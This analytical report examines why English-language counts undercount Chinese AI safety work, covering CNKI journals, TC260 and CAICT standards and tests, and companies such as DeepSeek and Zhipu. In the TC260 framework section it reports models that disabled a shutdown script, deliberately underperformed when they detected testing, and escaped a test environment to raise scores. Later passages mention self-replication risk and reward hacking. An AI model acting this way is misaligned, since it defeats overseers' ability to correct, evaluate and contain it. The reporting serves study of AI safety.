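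Some Chinese scholars don't use CNKI even when they write in Chinese about these subjects. *关于人工智能全球治理的分析* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 葛慧林, 谢国 and others, 2025) bases its account of global AI governance on 920 papers from Web of Science. Three of its five authors work at the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a major state funder of research. *基于CiteSpace的人工智能信任研究热点与演进路径可视化分析* (Guan, 2026) also uses a sample from Web of Science to study research on trust in AI.

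An international index is the natural choice for a study of global governance, and Web of Science records include the full reference lists that CiteSpace needs to map citations. Using Web of Science therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese scholars see the English-language literature as the one that matters.

### What the articles and theses contain

Many articles in Chinese computing journals are surveys. East View describes one from June 2021 on uses of AI in 5G networks, by researchers at Hangzhou Dianzi University, Zhejiang University and the University of Plymouth. The survey isn't about safety, but its format is typical, with the full text in Chinese and the abstract and index entry in English. It had over 2,700 downloads, far more than most research papers get.

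A Chinese-language survey of attacks on language models would be useful to a Chinese student entering the field, but a foreign specialist would probably learn little from it if most of the papers it summarises are in English. It still adds as much to a simple count of papers as one with a new result.

Governance articles tend to be short and general. Gui Changni (桂畅旎, 2024), in *人工智能内生安全治理及发展趋势研究*, discusses the "endogenous" safety of AI, meaning the safety properties that come from the technology itself and the way people use it. Gui works at the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, a state body. The article recommends making systems more stable, interpretable and transparent, and combining self-discipline by producers with regulation and feedback from users. Judging by its abstract, the five-page article is a policy essay.

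Journal authors translate *anquan* as inconsistently as official translators do. Gui's abstract uses both "safety" and "security" in its opening sentence. Gui's English title has "safety governance", but Chen and Chen (陈璐 and 陈方, 2026) translate the same four characters as "security governance" in *数智赋能的生成式人工智能(GenAI)安全治理研究现状计量分析*, a quantitative study of research on governing generative AI.

Master's and doctoral theses are harder to describe. East View's 27,000 AI theses make up about 13% of its AI items, excluding patents, but there is no breakdown by subject, so the figure of 540 safety theses is only a guess. Doctoral theses from leading groups are often built around papers that already exist in English. A thesis from a less prominent university may be the only public record of an experiment, such as a test of how easily small changes to an image fool a traffic-sign classifier. Foreign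 researchers have struggled to find out which kind is more common since CNKI suspended overseas access to its thesis database in 2023.

Foreign researchers have studied military journals more closely than any other part of this literature. For the CSET report *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick searched CNKI for pairs of keywords on AI and warfare. He screened the results by title and abstract, read the 130 relevant articles from 2020 to 2022 in full, and then concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing and using military AI.

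Of these 59 articles, 20 came from authors at the People's Liberation Army (PLA) or its academies, 16 from engineers and researchers in the defence industry, and 12 from academics at universities without PLA ties. The other 11 had no listed affiliation or came from elsewhere. Over three-quarters appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies.

Many of the authors worry about AI that isn't trustworthy enough for war. They write that unreliable systems could start or escalate a conflict, kill civilians, fire on their own side or fight badly. They criticise the PLA's standards and its testing and evaluation of AI systems. In CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict*, Bresnick adds that many of them fear rapid, uncontrollable escalation, even to nuclear war.

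These concerns are close to what an English-speaking researcher would call AI safety, though the articles are mostly about problems and recommendations. Only one of the seven categories Bresnick sorted them into is for technical papers on specific technologies. He cautions that the authors may not know the PLA's latest systems or have permission to write about them, and that censorship, including self-censorship, could remove the sharpest criticism. Because his keywords were about warfare, the 130 articles don't show how common such concerns are in CNKI as a whole.

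Foreign researchers still have some access to academic journals with PLA affiliations. RAND (2026) collected more than 100 articles published in 16 of them between January 2024 and July 2025.

### Does CNKI hold safety research that foreigners don't know about?

One view is that CNKI contains a large body of safety research unknown abroad. Another is that it adds mostly surveys, policy essays and applications, because China's leading machine learning groups publish in English. The available evidence is about AI research in general, and which view it supports depends on the institution.

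The best evidence for the first view comes from China's security forces. According to CSET's *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces*, 51,602 of the AI papers their researchers published between 2010 and 2019, or 93%, are available only in CNKI. Across all subjects, 83% of their papers are in Chinese, so they are even more likely to use Chinese when they write about AI. In a follow-up study, CSET looked at the Strategic Support Force and the Equipment Development Department, two PLA bodies that it considers key drivers of military AI. It found no AI publications by either outside CNKI for 2010 to 2020, so English-language data would miss all their published AI work.

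The same study found a different pattern at the Seven Sons of National Defence, seven universities under the industry ministry, including Beihang University and Harbin Institute of Technology, that work on military technology but mostly teach civilians. In 2018 the seven published more AI papers outside CNKI than in it for the first time, by 3,802 to 3,781. PLA universities also increased their English-language publishing from 2017 on, though they still published more often in Chinese.

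Leading AI conferences publish almost entirely in English. Schoeberl and colleagues gathered about 88,000 papers from these conferences since 2010. A quarter had an author at a Chinese institution, and only 1% had any Chinese text. These conferences matter a great deal to careers in machine learning, so a research group with a new alignment method has strong reason to submit it there rather than to a Chinese journal.

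CSET's counts also include a lot of work that isn't AI research in a narrow sense, such as applications, because a paper qualifies if its title, abstract or full text contains one of the AI keywords. By this measure, 32% of everything that authors at the Ministry of Public Security published in 2020 was AI research. Much of this is probably about using face recognition or data analysis in police work rather than developing new algorithms.

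Groups that publish in English also publish a lot in Chinese. According to a CSET note, Tsinghua University alone had more than 1,600 AI publications in CNKI in 2020. Tsinghua is one of the biggest producers of safety research in ETO's data, so its Chinese output could include safety work. But most of those publications may come from engineers, doctors and lawyers who use AI without doing machine learning research.

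The second view is probably right about frontier safety research. Testing or changing a large model takes money, computing power and specialised staff, and the groups that have these mostly publish in English. A major Chinese result on detecting deception in language models, for example, would be unlikely to appear only in a Chinese-language journal.

English-speaking experts had barely examined Chinese military articles on AI reliability, even though they were openly available. Bresnick notes that his findings contradict some American discussions, which assume that the PLA has few misgivings about using unreliable AI. Chinese writing on AI law and ethics may also have been overlooked, though to a lesser degree. In *人工智能伦理的研究趋势、挑战与治理*, Wang Xueqian and Ni Shiguang of Tsinghua's Shenzhen campus complain that the existing literature on AI ethics concentrates on Europe and the United States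 and neglects China's circumstances. An article about how Chinese courts should treat harm caused by an algorithm is mainly of interest to readers in China, and its author may never want an English version.

The hardest part to assess is ordinary technical work on robustness, explainability and bias by researchers outside the leading groups. ETO's definition covers this work, and Chinese computing and engineering journals probably publish a fair amount of it. Some of it must be original, and some will apply known methods to a new dataset. Finding out how much is original would require reading a random sample of these articles, which no published study seems to have done.

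### Articles that exist in both languages

A group may publish the same result at an English-language conference and in a Chinese journal. If this is common, adding CNKI to a count would count some research twice, because duplicate records are hard to match across languages. It is not known how often Chinese articles repeat English papers by the same authors.

The existing counts limit how many of the Chinese papers can be repeats of English ones. If each English paper has at most one Chinese version, there can't be more repeats than English papers. The security forces' 51,602 Chinese papers are 93% of their total, which leaves about 3,900 in other venues. So at most 3,900 of the Chinese papers, or about 8%, can be repeats. The table applies the same reasoning to the other comparisons.

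| Group | Period | AI papers in CNKI | Papers elsewhere | Highest possible share of repeats in CNKI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security forces | 2010–2019 | 51,602 | about 3,900 | 8% |
| "Machine learning" in Chinese and English | to 2019 | 10,733 | 4,365 (Scopus only) | 41% |
| Seven Sons universities | 2018 | 3,781 | 3,802 | 100% |

The limit for the security forces is fairly firm, though CSET points out that some PLA staff may publish under other affiliations, and any English papers they published that way would be missing from the 3,900. The limit for machine learning is weaker because it leaves out English papers that aren't in Scopus. The numbers set no limit for the Seven Sons. Every Chinese paper from 2018 could in theory have an English counterpart, but this is unlikely because many of the researchers work in different departments and write for different readers.

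Repeat publication of the same work is probably most common among the researchers who matter most for frontier safety. A group with an English paper on a large model can easily turn it into a Chinese article, and its doctoral students may reuse the results in their theses. A single experiment could then appear as a conference paper, a journal article and a thesis chapter, and simply adding CNKI to English-language data would count it three times.

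## What safety work do Chinese government and standards bodies publish outside journals?

Even a count that included CNKI would leave out the safety documents that Chinese government and standards bodies post on their own websites and social media accounts. The two most important bodies here are TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, which writes frameworks, guides and standards, and CAICT, the research institute under the industry ministry, which tests models and publishes some of the results. CAICT's tests come closest to research, and even specialists who read Chinese have trouble keeping track of them.

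Whether a missing document matters to a comparison between countries depends on what it contains. Some documents report measurements, such as how often a model produces harmful text under attack, and these resemble the results of a research paper. Others set requirements for companies or review risks that other people have already described. These may influence Chinese companies more than any paper does, but they add little to what researchers know about how models behave.

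| Document | Date | What it mainly does |
|---|---|---|
| TC260: AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 to 3.0 | September 2024 to September 2026 | Reviews risks and gives guidance |
| TC260: emergency-response guide for generative AI | September 2025 | Sets out procedures for companies |
| TC260: 90-page report on agent safety | 2026 | Reviews risks and proposes standards |
| CAICT: first round of its safety benchmark | April 2024 | Reports measurements |
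| CAICT: tests of 15 coding models | July 2025 | Reports measurements |
| CAICT: two research reports | 2025 | Review risks and include some measurements |
| CAICT: 2026 evaluation round | June and July 2026 | Measures, then certifies |

### TC260's framework

TC260, a committee within China's national standards body, has released a version of its voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. TC260 supplied the English text of *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) itself. The 2025 version kept the same structure but classified risks more finely and added new principles for grading them, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

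The latest version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, 3.0, came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 compiled it with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, reports that 26 bodies contributed.

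TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) contains the full Chinese text in about 48 pages, followed by about 80 pages of English. It covers risks in the technology itself, risks from how people use it, and wider effects on society, and suggests countermeasures.

Frontier safety researchers study some of these risks. In a text box, TC260 describes models that refused an instruction to shut down and disabled the shutdown script, models that detected they were being tested and deliberately did worse, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports without naming the models or companies. The box is good evidence that a Chinese standards body takes such findings seriously, but researchers would need the original reports for the findings themselves.

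Other entries have little to do with AI safety as the term is used in English. TC260 counts foreign export controls that cut off chips and software as an inherent risk of AI, and OhmyNews mentions entries on cognitive warfare, cultural diversity and carbon targets. The English text is also inconsistent, translating the same Chinese term (衍生) as "secondary" in one table-of-contents heading and "derivative" in another.

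The biggest change in version 3.0 is its focus on agents and robots. OhmyNews cites Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, as saying that version 1.0 concentrated on the technology and its uses, version 2.0 added effects on jobs and ethics, and version 3.0 turned to AI that carries out tasks. An appendix advises companies to give each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, to have a person approve risky operations, and to cancel the agent's credentials when they retire it.

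### Reports, guides and standards

TC260's 90-page report on agent safety resembles a survey paper. The newsletter AI Safety in China explains that the report groups risks by four things an agent does (perceiving, planning, remembering and acting) and offers measures against each of 11 threats. Most are near-term problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to the next. The report also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to step in, which suggests some concern about loss of control. TC260 proposes eight standards and gives priority to six of them for the next one to two years. The newsletter mentions no experiments. If a university group had published the same 90 pages in an English-language journal, ETO's data would probably count them as one safety article.

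TC260 also has a numbered series of technical research reports, and one of them helps to explain why such work stays out of English-language data. The report, on industrial embodied AI (AI that controls machines such as factory robots), has a number, a version, a date (March 2026) and eight named authors, which is most of what a database record needs. But TC260's secretariat owns the copyright and forbids copying or translating any part of the report without written permission. Under arXiv's translation rules, the authors therefore couldn't post it there without the secretariat's permission.

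The emergency-response guide tells companies that run generative AI services how to classify and handle security incidents, and it supports China's 2023 rules on those services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that TC260 defines ten categories of incident, including harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks. Companies rank an incident's severity partly by the importance of the affected service and the size of the losses. The guide contains no findings, but it could be useful to companies anywhere.

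TC260's national standards are more authoritative, and companies use its generative AI requirements to prepare the assessments they file with regulators. *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET's English translation of the final standard on generative AI services, notes that the standard includes procedures for keeping personal information and unlicensed copyrighted works out of training data. CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, given how fast Chinese companies release models.

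An early draft of TC260's February 2024 technical document mentioned long-term risks such as AI deception and the production of biological weapons, but the first draft of the national standard based on that document did not. A researcher who counted only the final standards would therefore find less concern about extreme risks than appears in the drafts.

A finished standard isn't always public. China issued the final version of its standard on the safety of training data in April 2025, but when CSET later published *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, its translation of the draft, it had not seen a public copy of the full final text. CSET also says in *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* that the standards body has recently become less transparent.

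Agents are now the main subject of new rules. Digital Policy Alert lists TC260 guidelines of 1 July 2026 for organisations that deploy agents, and a draft guide on agent interaction was open for comment until 12 August. That summer, China's standards authority also approved work on a mandatory national standard for agents that serve the public. The People's Posts and Telecommunications News reports that China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, and two state institutes are leading the drafting, and calls the standard the first mandatory one of its kind in the world. The official notice, SAC's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), covers 29 projects for mandatory standards but only one planned English edition.

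English-speaking standards specialists can follow much of this work. For example, SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) describes in English a TC260 meeting held in Zhuhai in spring 2026, where AI safety was the main theme. But SESEC writes for European standards organisations, and few people who count research papers are likely to read it.

A few Chinese documents are written in English because they are submitted to international standards bodies. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes 55 measures for testing agents. Four China Mobile employees wrote it and submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. China's industry ministry is among the sponsors of a draft on handling generative AI incidents, *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident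 management* (2026), at the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The China Mobile text describes how to run tests but reports no results, and the ITU text gives guidance. Databases of papers don't normally collect either kind of document.

### What CAICT measures

CAICT has carried out AI evaluations for others since 2018. It also runs the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which helps it persuade companies to take part in the evaluations. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a 2024 survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that companies also take part because they can show their scores to potential customers.

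In April 2024, CAICT announced the first results of its AI Safety Benchmark in Chinese on WeChat. The tests covered familiar subjects such as violent content and bias, and some related to loss of control. Ding translates one of the latter as "appeal for power", while the IAPS survey translates what appears to be the same item as "appeals for rights". The Chinese words for power (权力) and rights (权利) sound the same and differ by one character. A test for power-seeking would interest frontier safety researchers much more than a test of whether a model asks for rights, but it is unclear from the English sources which one CAICT ran.

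Later updates were narrower. The one for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up.

CAICT's two research reports from 2025 have nearly identical English titles, and both combine reviews with measurements. The report on AI safety governance has four authors, from CAICT, the industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. It draws heavily on foreign work, including a German paper on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). It also gives the results of CAICT's hallucination tests, in which all 15 models made things up more than 10% of the time, at widely varying rates.

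The other report, from November 2025, summarises several rounds of safety tests. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. About 6% of the reasoning texts touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT calls a new type of content risk. The report also describes a Peking University finding that a short question about paths in a tree (a mathematical structure) could make R1 reason without stopping.

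In another test, attacks on a Chinese reasoning model raised its rate of harmful output by 200%. CAICT did not name the model, and ChinAI, Ding's newsletter, quotes the result without a starting rate. The increase could have been from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%, so another researcher could hardly check the result or compare it with others.

CAICT's 2026 round of tests covers five areas, only some of which concern model safety. It tests coding models, the platforms companies use to develop large models, and AI smartphones. It also tests agents that automate security work, which ETO's definition of AI safety would probably exclude. Another test measures how much coding an AI system can do on its own, which sounds closer to capabilities research.

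### One test round, from start to finish

English-speaking researchers may see little of a CAICT testing round, as with the July 2025 tests of coding models. CAICT tested 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. It graded one as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high.

CAICT published detailed scores for the two high-risk models, but most of its results are anonymous. The totals show that at least five of the nine Qwen models were medium or high risk, because only four models got one of the two better grades. They don't show which Qwen models these were, or whether DeepSeek's two models did any better, so a company choosing a coding model would learn very little from them.

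CAICT released the test results in July 2025 and included them in its November report, a 40-page PDF in Chinese. Ding's newsletter, ChinAI, summarized them in English in 2026. Ding reads Chinese and had followed CAICT's benchmark since it began, but he initially overlooked these tests and concluded in an earlier issue that the benchmark had shrunk to cover little more than hallucination. He later corrected himself.

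This CAICT round tested the safety of 15 models from leading Chinese developers, so its content belongs in a count of safety research more than that of many survey papers already included. It is unknown whether arXiv or any index has a record of the round, but this seems unlikely for a government report. CAICT's staff would probably have had to write it up separately as a paper for ETO to count it.

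### How the work is spread among institutions

China has no single counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up in late 2023, so there is no one website to check. The IAPS researchers looked for the nearest equivalents by reading English-language reports on Chinese AI safety and searching Google, the Chinese search engine Sogou and government websites in Chinese. They included only government-linked bodies that did research, set standards or worked on international cooperation. Their full paper, *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, recommends five of them as partners for foreign institutes.

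They suggest CAICT for discussing evaluations, TC260 for standards, and Shanghai AI Lab for technical research. For international cooperation, they recommend the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-funded laboratory, and an institute at Tsinghua University that works on AI governance.

BAAI runs an open evaluation platform called FlagEval. Its section on safety and values includes tests for content that harms China's national image or "maliciously slanders the CCP", and tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks. The director of another state laboratory, Peng Cheng Lab, co-wrote an article on the risks of artificial general intelligence in the *Chinese Journal of Engineering Science* in 2021. Beijing and Shanghai have set up municipal bodies with "AI safety" in their names.

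The China AI Safety and Development Association dates from February 2025 and has a contact address at Tsinghua. Its members include CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI, which continue to run their own evaluations, and the association did not bring this work together. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents, found that the association mainly represents China abroad and advises the government, and did not seem set up to test models itself.

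A researcher who looked only for the association's publications would therefore miss nearly all of its members' safety testing. Singer and colleagues add that these tests cover topics from national image to whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals, and that the tests' quality is sometimes unclear. Their account dates from June 2025, and the association may have taken on more since then.

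### Shanghai AI Lab publishes on arXiv

State-backed safety work can still appear in English-language data. Shanghai AI Lab's main purpose is to support China's AI industry, but much of its safety research is on arXiv in English. The IAPS survey cites several examples from the lab. SALAD-Bench tests models for many risks, including help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. FLAMES tests how well models follow human values in Chinese, and PsySafe examines the safety of several agents working together. The survey instead cites WeChat and CAICT's own website for CAICT's tests and reports.

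The lab also worked on agent safety at about the same time as TC260. Its AgentDoG system monitors an agent, flags unsafe behaviour, and explains where the risk came from and what harm could follow. According to AI Safety in China, the researchers openly released the monitoring models in three sizes, along with a benchmark of 500 human-checked agent interactions. They claim that AgentDoG diagnoses failures better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. ETO and Concordia AI can count a paper like AgentDoG, but both probably leave out TC260's 90 pages on the same subject.

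The lab's researchers have much the same reasons to publish in English as a university group does. CAICT and TC260 write mainly for Chinese companies and officials, who read Chinese and don't need a document to appear in a journal to trust it. If this explanation is right, English-language data include a fair share of the state's laboratory research but miss most of its testing and rule-making.

### British and American institutes also publish outside journals

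English-language data also miss some government safety work from Britain and the United States. The IAPS survey cites the British institute's May 2024 model tests from the institute's own website, which ETO's corpus would not normally cover. That report didn't name the models either, identifying them only by colour. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American institute, posts its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework on its website, much as TC260 does with its own framework. A fair comparison of the three countries would count such documents for all of them or for none.

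The British and American reports are much easier to find and use, though. They are in English, and most are on the websites of two institutions. NIST usually gives its technical reports a DOI, which helps indexes such as OpenAlex include them. The British institute's staff also post research papers on arXiv, so databases include at least part of their testing work.

The American and British institutes test for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, as Singer and colleagues describe, and much of that work would count as frontier safety research. CAICT's published tests are mostly about harmful content, hallucination and insecure code. A fair comparison would include both, sorted by subject, with a total for each country. Nobody seems to have counted CAICT's test rounds or the reports the British and American institutes publish outside the indexes.

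## What safety work do Chinese AI companies leave unpublished?

Chinese AI companies do more safety testing than they publish. The law requires them to test any chatbot they offer to the public, but not to release the results. Most of these required tests check for banned or offensive content. It is much less clear whether the companies also test for severe risks, such as a model helping with biological weapons. For DeepSeek, the company that outsiders have examined most closely, the evidence on this is a single newspaper report based on unnamed sources.

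Outsiders can be most certain that the compulsory tests took place, because regulators hold files on them. Journalists have reported other work that the companies never confirmed. There may also be work that nobody outside the companies can confirm. Its extent is a guess, though companies sometimes reveal part of it by publishing it later.

### The files that regulators hold

China's rules for generative AI services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services for the public in mainland China, but not to systems that a company only develops or uses internally. If a service could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots, the company must assess its safety and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which then adds the service to a register. The rules also give the authorities access to training data and model parameters, according to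 *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

Under TC260's February 2024 document, a company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Staff also check samples of the training data.

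If each of the 302 services registered by the end of 2024 had gone through this procedure once, the companies would have checked more than 300,000 answers. The number of registered services must be considerably higher by now, though it is unclear by how much. The CAC publishes the names of the services, so a researcher can tell that an assessment took place but not how the model performed.

The companies have little reason to fill that gap. Every service on the register has passed, so a company that announced a pass rate of, say, 93% would only risk looking worse than a rival with 97%. The question banks are probably also sensitive, because they have to include the political questions that a Chinese chatbot must not answer.

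A substantial part of the CAC's tests checks for alignment with the Party's own definitions of safety, according to Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26*, a newsletter on Chinese media and AI. Remler calls China's whole system of AI governance an instrument of political control. That description fits the compulsory tests better than it fits TC260's voluntary framework, which covers a wider range of risks.

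The files would therefore add less to a count of safety research than their number suggests. A paper on discriminatory answers would fall under ETO's definition, and some of the filed tests also check for such answers. But each filed test is a routine check on one product, and companies elsewhere rarely publish these checks in full either.

### DeepSeek's unpublished tests

In September 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had quietly tested its models for frontier risks and had not released the results. Chang and Hsiao summarised the report for DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. They add that the scope and timing of the tests are unknown, and that attempts to get a comment from DeepSeek failed.

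It is unclear what kind of risk DeepSeek tested for. Chang and Hsiao call the work a frontier risk evaluation, but they also say it assessed risks to public safety and social stability, terms that Chinese officials use for rumours and unrest too. If DeepSeek mainly tested for rumours and unrest, the work would be closer to the compulsory assessments than to what Anthropic or OpenAI publish.

Chang and Hsiao quote Sarah Sun, who runs the Singapore nonprofit AI Governance Exchange, on why Chinese companies publish so little. She argues that American companies publish risk assessments partly because doing so helps them raise money, while Chinese companies avoid talking about risk because regulators and investors in China are wary of models that sound dangerous. If she is right, Chinese companies have more reason to withhold results that show a serious problem than results that show none, so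 the few they publish would make Chinese models look safer than they are.

Others have published tests of the same models. Shanghai AI Lab examined DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and warned that AI systems might copy themselves onto other machines without human oversight. The lab could test these models because DeepSeek lets anyone download them. Testing a model that a company keeps on its own servers would be harder. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab can legally demand access to companies' models before release.

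In a count of papers, Shanghai AI Lab would get credit for safety research on DeepSeek's models and DeepSeek would get none, even if DeepSeek ran similar tests first.

### What the R1 paper revealed later

DeepSeek posted its paper on R1, the model that made it famous, as a preprint in January 2025. Nature published a peer-reviewed version that September. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is now much longer, with many supplements, including one on safety, and it explains how the company trained the model to avoid harmful answers.

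DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with model-written answers and labelled each answer safe or unsafe according to a set of guidelines. It used these labels to train a safety reward model, which scores new answers. In R1's last stage of training, DeepSeek used the scores to reward R1 for safe answers. The scores covered R1's written reasoning as well as its answers. By comparison, the dataset DeepSeek used to teach R1 to be helpful had 66,000 pairs of answers.

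These details appear to be new since January. The original preprint named harmlessness as one aim of the final training stage but said little about how DeepSeek pursued it. The company must have built the dataset before it released R1, because it used the dataset to train the model. So for about eight months, an outsider could have wrongly concluded that DeepSeek had done hardly any safety training.

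Peer review may have led DeepSeek to publish the details, since reviewers can ask for what a company leaves out and the timing fits. But DeepSeek may have planned to publish them anyway, and this is one case. Few companies could repeat it, because they mostly describe their models in technical reports that no journal reviews. Even after peer review, DeepSeek mentions "predefined safety guidelines" in the main text without listing them.

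The abstract of the R1 paper is entirely about reasoning, so ETO's classifier would almost certainly treat the paper as capabilities research. Even the published safety details, including a dataset of 106,000 labelled prompts, would then add nothing to China's total in ETO's safety figures.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose, found similar limits in what DeepSeek discloses. Its *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company zero on each of the first ten items, which cover where its training data came from and how it treated the people who produced it. DeepSeek gets credit for explaining its synthetic data (training text that other models wrote), and the scorers note that the *Nature* paper made that explanation clearer.

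DeepSeek says it uses automatic filters to remove hate speech, pornography and violence from its raw data, and combines algorithms with human review to reduce bias. On this item, which concerns safety more directly, Stanford CRFM gave the company points for stating its methods and their purpose but none for explaining how it carries them out. Outsiders therefore can't tell how well the filters work.

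### New signs in 2026

The clearest change in 2026 came from Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad. In August it announced GLM-5.3, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company delayed releasing its weights for two weeks to do safety work. Only selected security partners could use the model in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen of Reuters quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

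Zhipu also published some results, including a score of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds known vulnerabilities. That was higher than the scores of the Anthropic and OpenAI models Zhipu compared it with. Frontier safety researchers would count this as a dangerous-capability evaluation. But a company can publish such a score to advertise a model as easily as to warn about it, and Zhipu had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to get better at these tasks.

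A high CyberGym score also doesn't measure whether the safeguards hold. Baptista and Chen list several that Zhipu added, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's actions, and training to reject malicious tasks. Zhipu admits that it can't control how people change or use the model once they have the weights. According to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu released the weights after the two weeks under an open licence, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their strongest models for cybersecurity work.

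ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has reportedly set up a department for AI data and safety. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) relays a Chinese report that the department ranks alongside Seed, ByteDance's model research group, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The department's head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok.

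The department seems to do less safety research than its name suggests. It grew out of a global data team from 2023, and it reportedly finds, generates and cleans training data, sets standards and checks quality. Some of that work affects how safe a model is. But the "safety" in the English name is probably a translation of *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, so the department may be at least as concerned with data security. The announcement is therefore weak evidence of a new safety research group.

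DeepSeek does safety work on reward hacking but doesn't call it safety work. Reward hacking happens when a model learns to get high scores in training without doing what its designers wanted. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek explains that it scored answers to reasoning problems with fixed rules, such as checking whether the final number is correct, because models that act as judges are easy to fool. It did use model judges for general questions, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use can lead to reward hacking.

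Alignment researchers study the same problem, and many regard it as central. DeepSeek had a practical reason to solve it because a model that cheats in training performs worse. The company has continued this work with agents, and Concordia AI covered its methods in a brief of 15 October 2026. Companies probably publish a fair amount of this kind of safety work inside papers about making models more capable, and counts based on abstracts miss it, whether or not the company is Chinese.

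### What outside assessors find

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies from several countries promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. Such a framework sets out which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release and what the company would do about it. By October 2025, none of the Chinese companies that signed had done so, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which also reports patchy compliance worldwide. DeepSeek did not join a later round of commitments.

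The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, three of them Chinese. A panel of seven experts graded each company on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published safety frameworks, while DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and the French company Mistral had not. DeepSeek received an F overall, and Zhipu and Alibaba each received a D-.

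The reviewers wrote that all three Chinese companies' grades largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than anything the companies chose to do, and that leaving extreme risks entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity". They found that Zhipu was more open than the other two, and that Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

These grades are based mostly on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. It sent the companies a survey to fill some of the gaps, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company to reply.

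The grades are also hard to interpret as a trend. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) gave the three Chinese companies a D or D+ for risk assessment, and the July 2026 edition gave all three an F. Anthropic and OpenAI also fell, from B to C+, so stricter marking probably explains part of the drop. The July edition came too early to include Zhipu's handling of GLM-5.3.

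### Do they do little, or disclose little?

Chinese AI companies may publish little safety work because they do little of it, or because they do a reasonable amount and keep it to themselves. These explanations lead to different predictions, some of which can be checked.

If Chinese AI companies do little safety work, their models should do badly in outside tests, reviewers and survey researchers who ask for more should find nothing new, and people in the industry should describe safety as a chore. If the companies do more than they disclose, their models should do better in outside tests than their publications suggest, and earlier unpublished work should come to light when someone with enough standing asks for it.

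The July 2026 index allows a rough check of the first point because it grades documentation and measured behaviour separately. Its risk assessment grades depend on the tests a company has documented. Its grades for current harms depend partly on benchmarks that outside groups run, and a company can't avoid these tests once its model is public.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|
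| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- |
| xAI | D- | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | F | C- |
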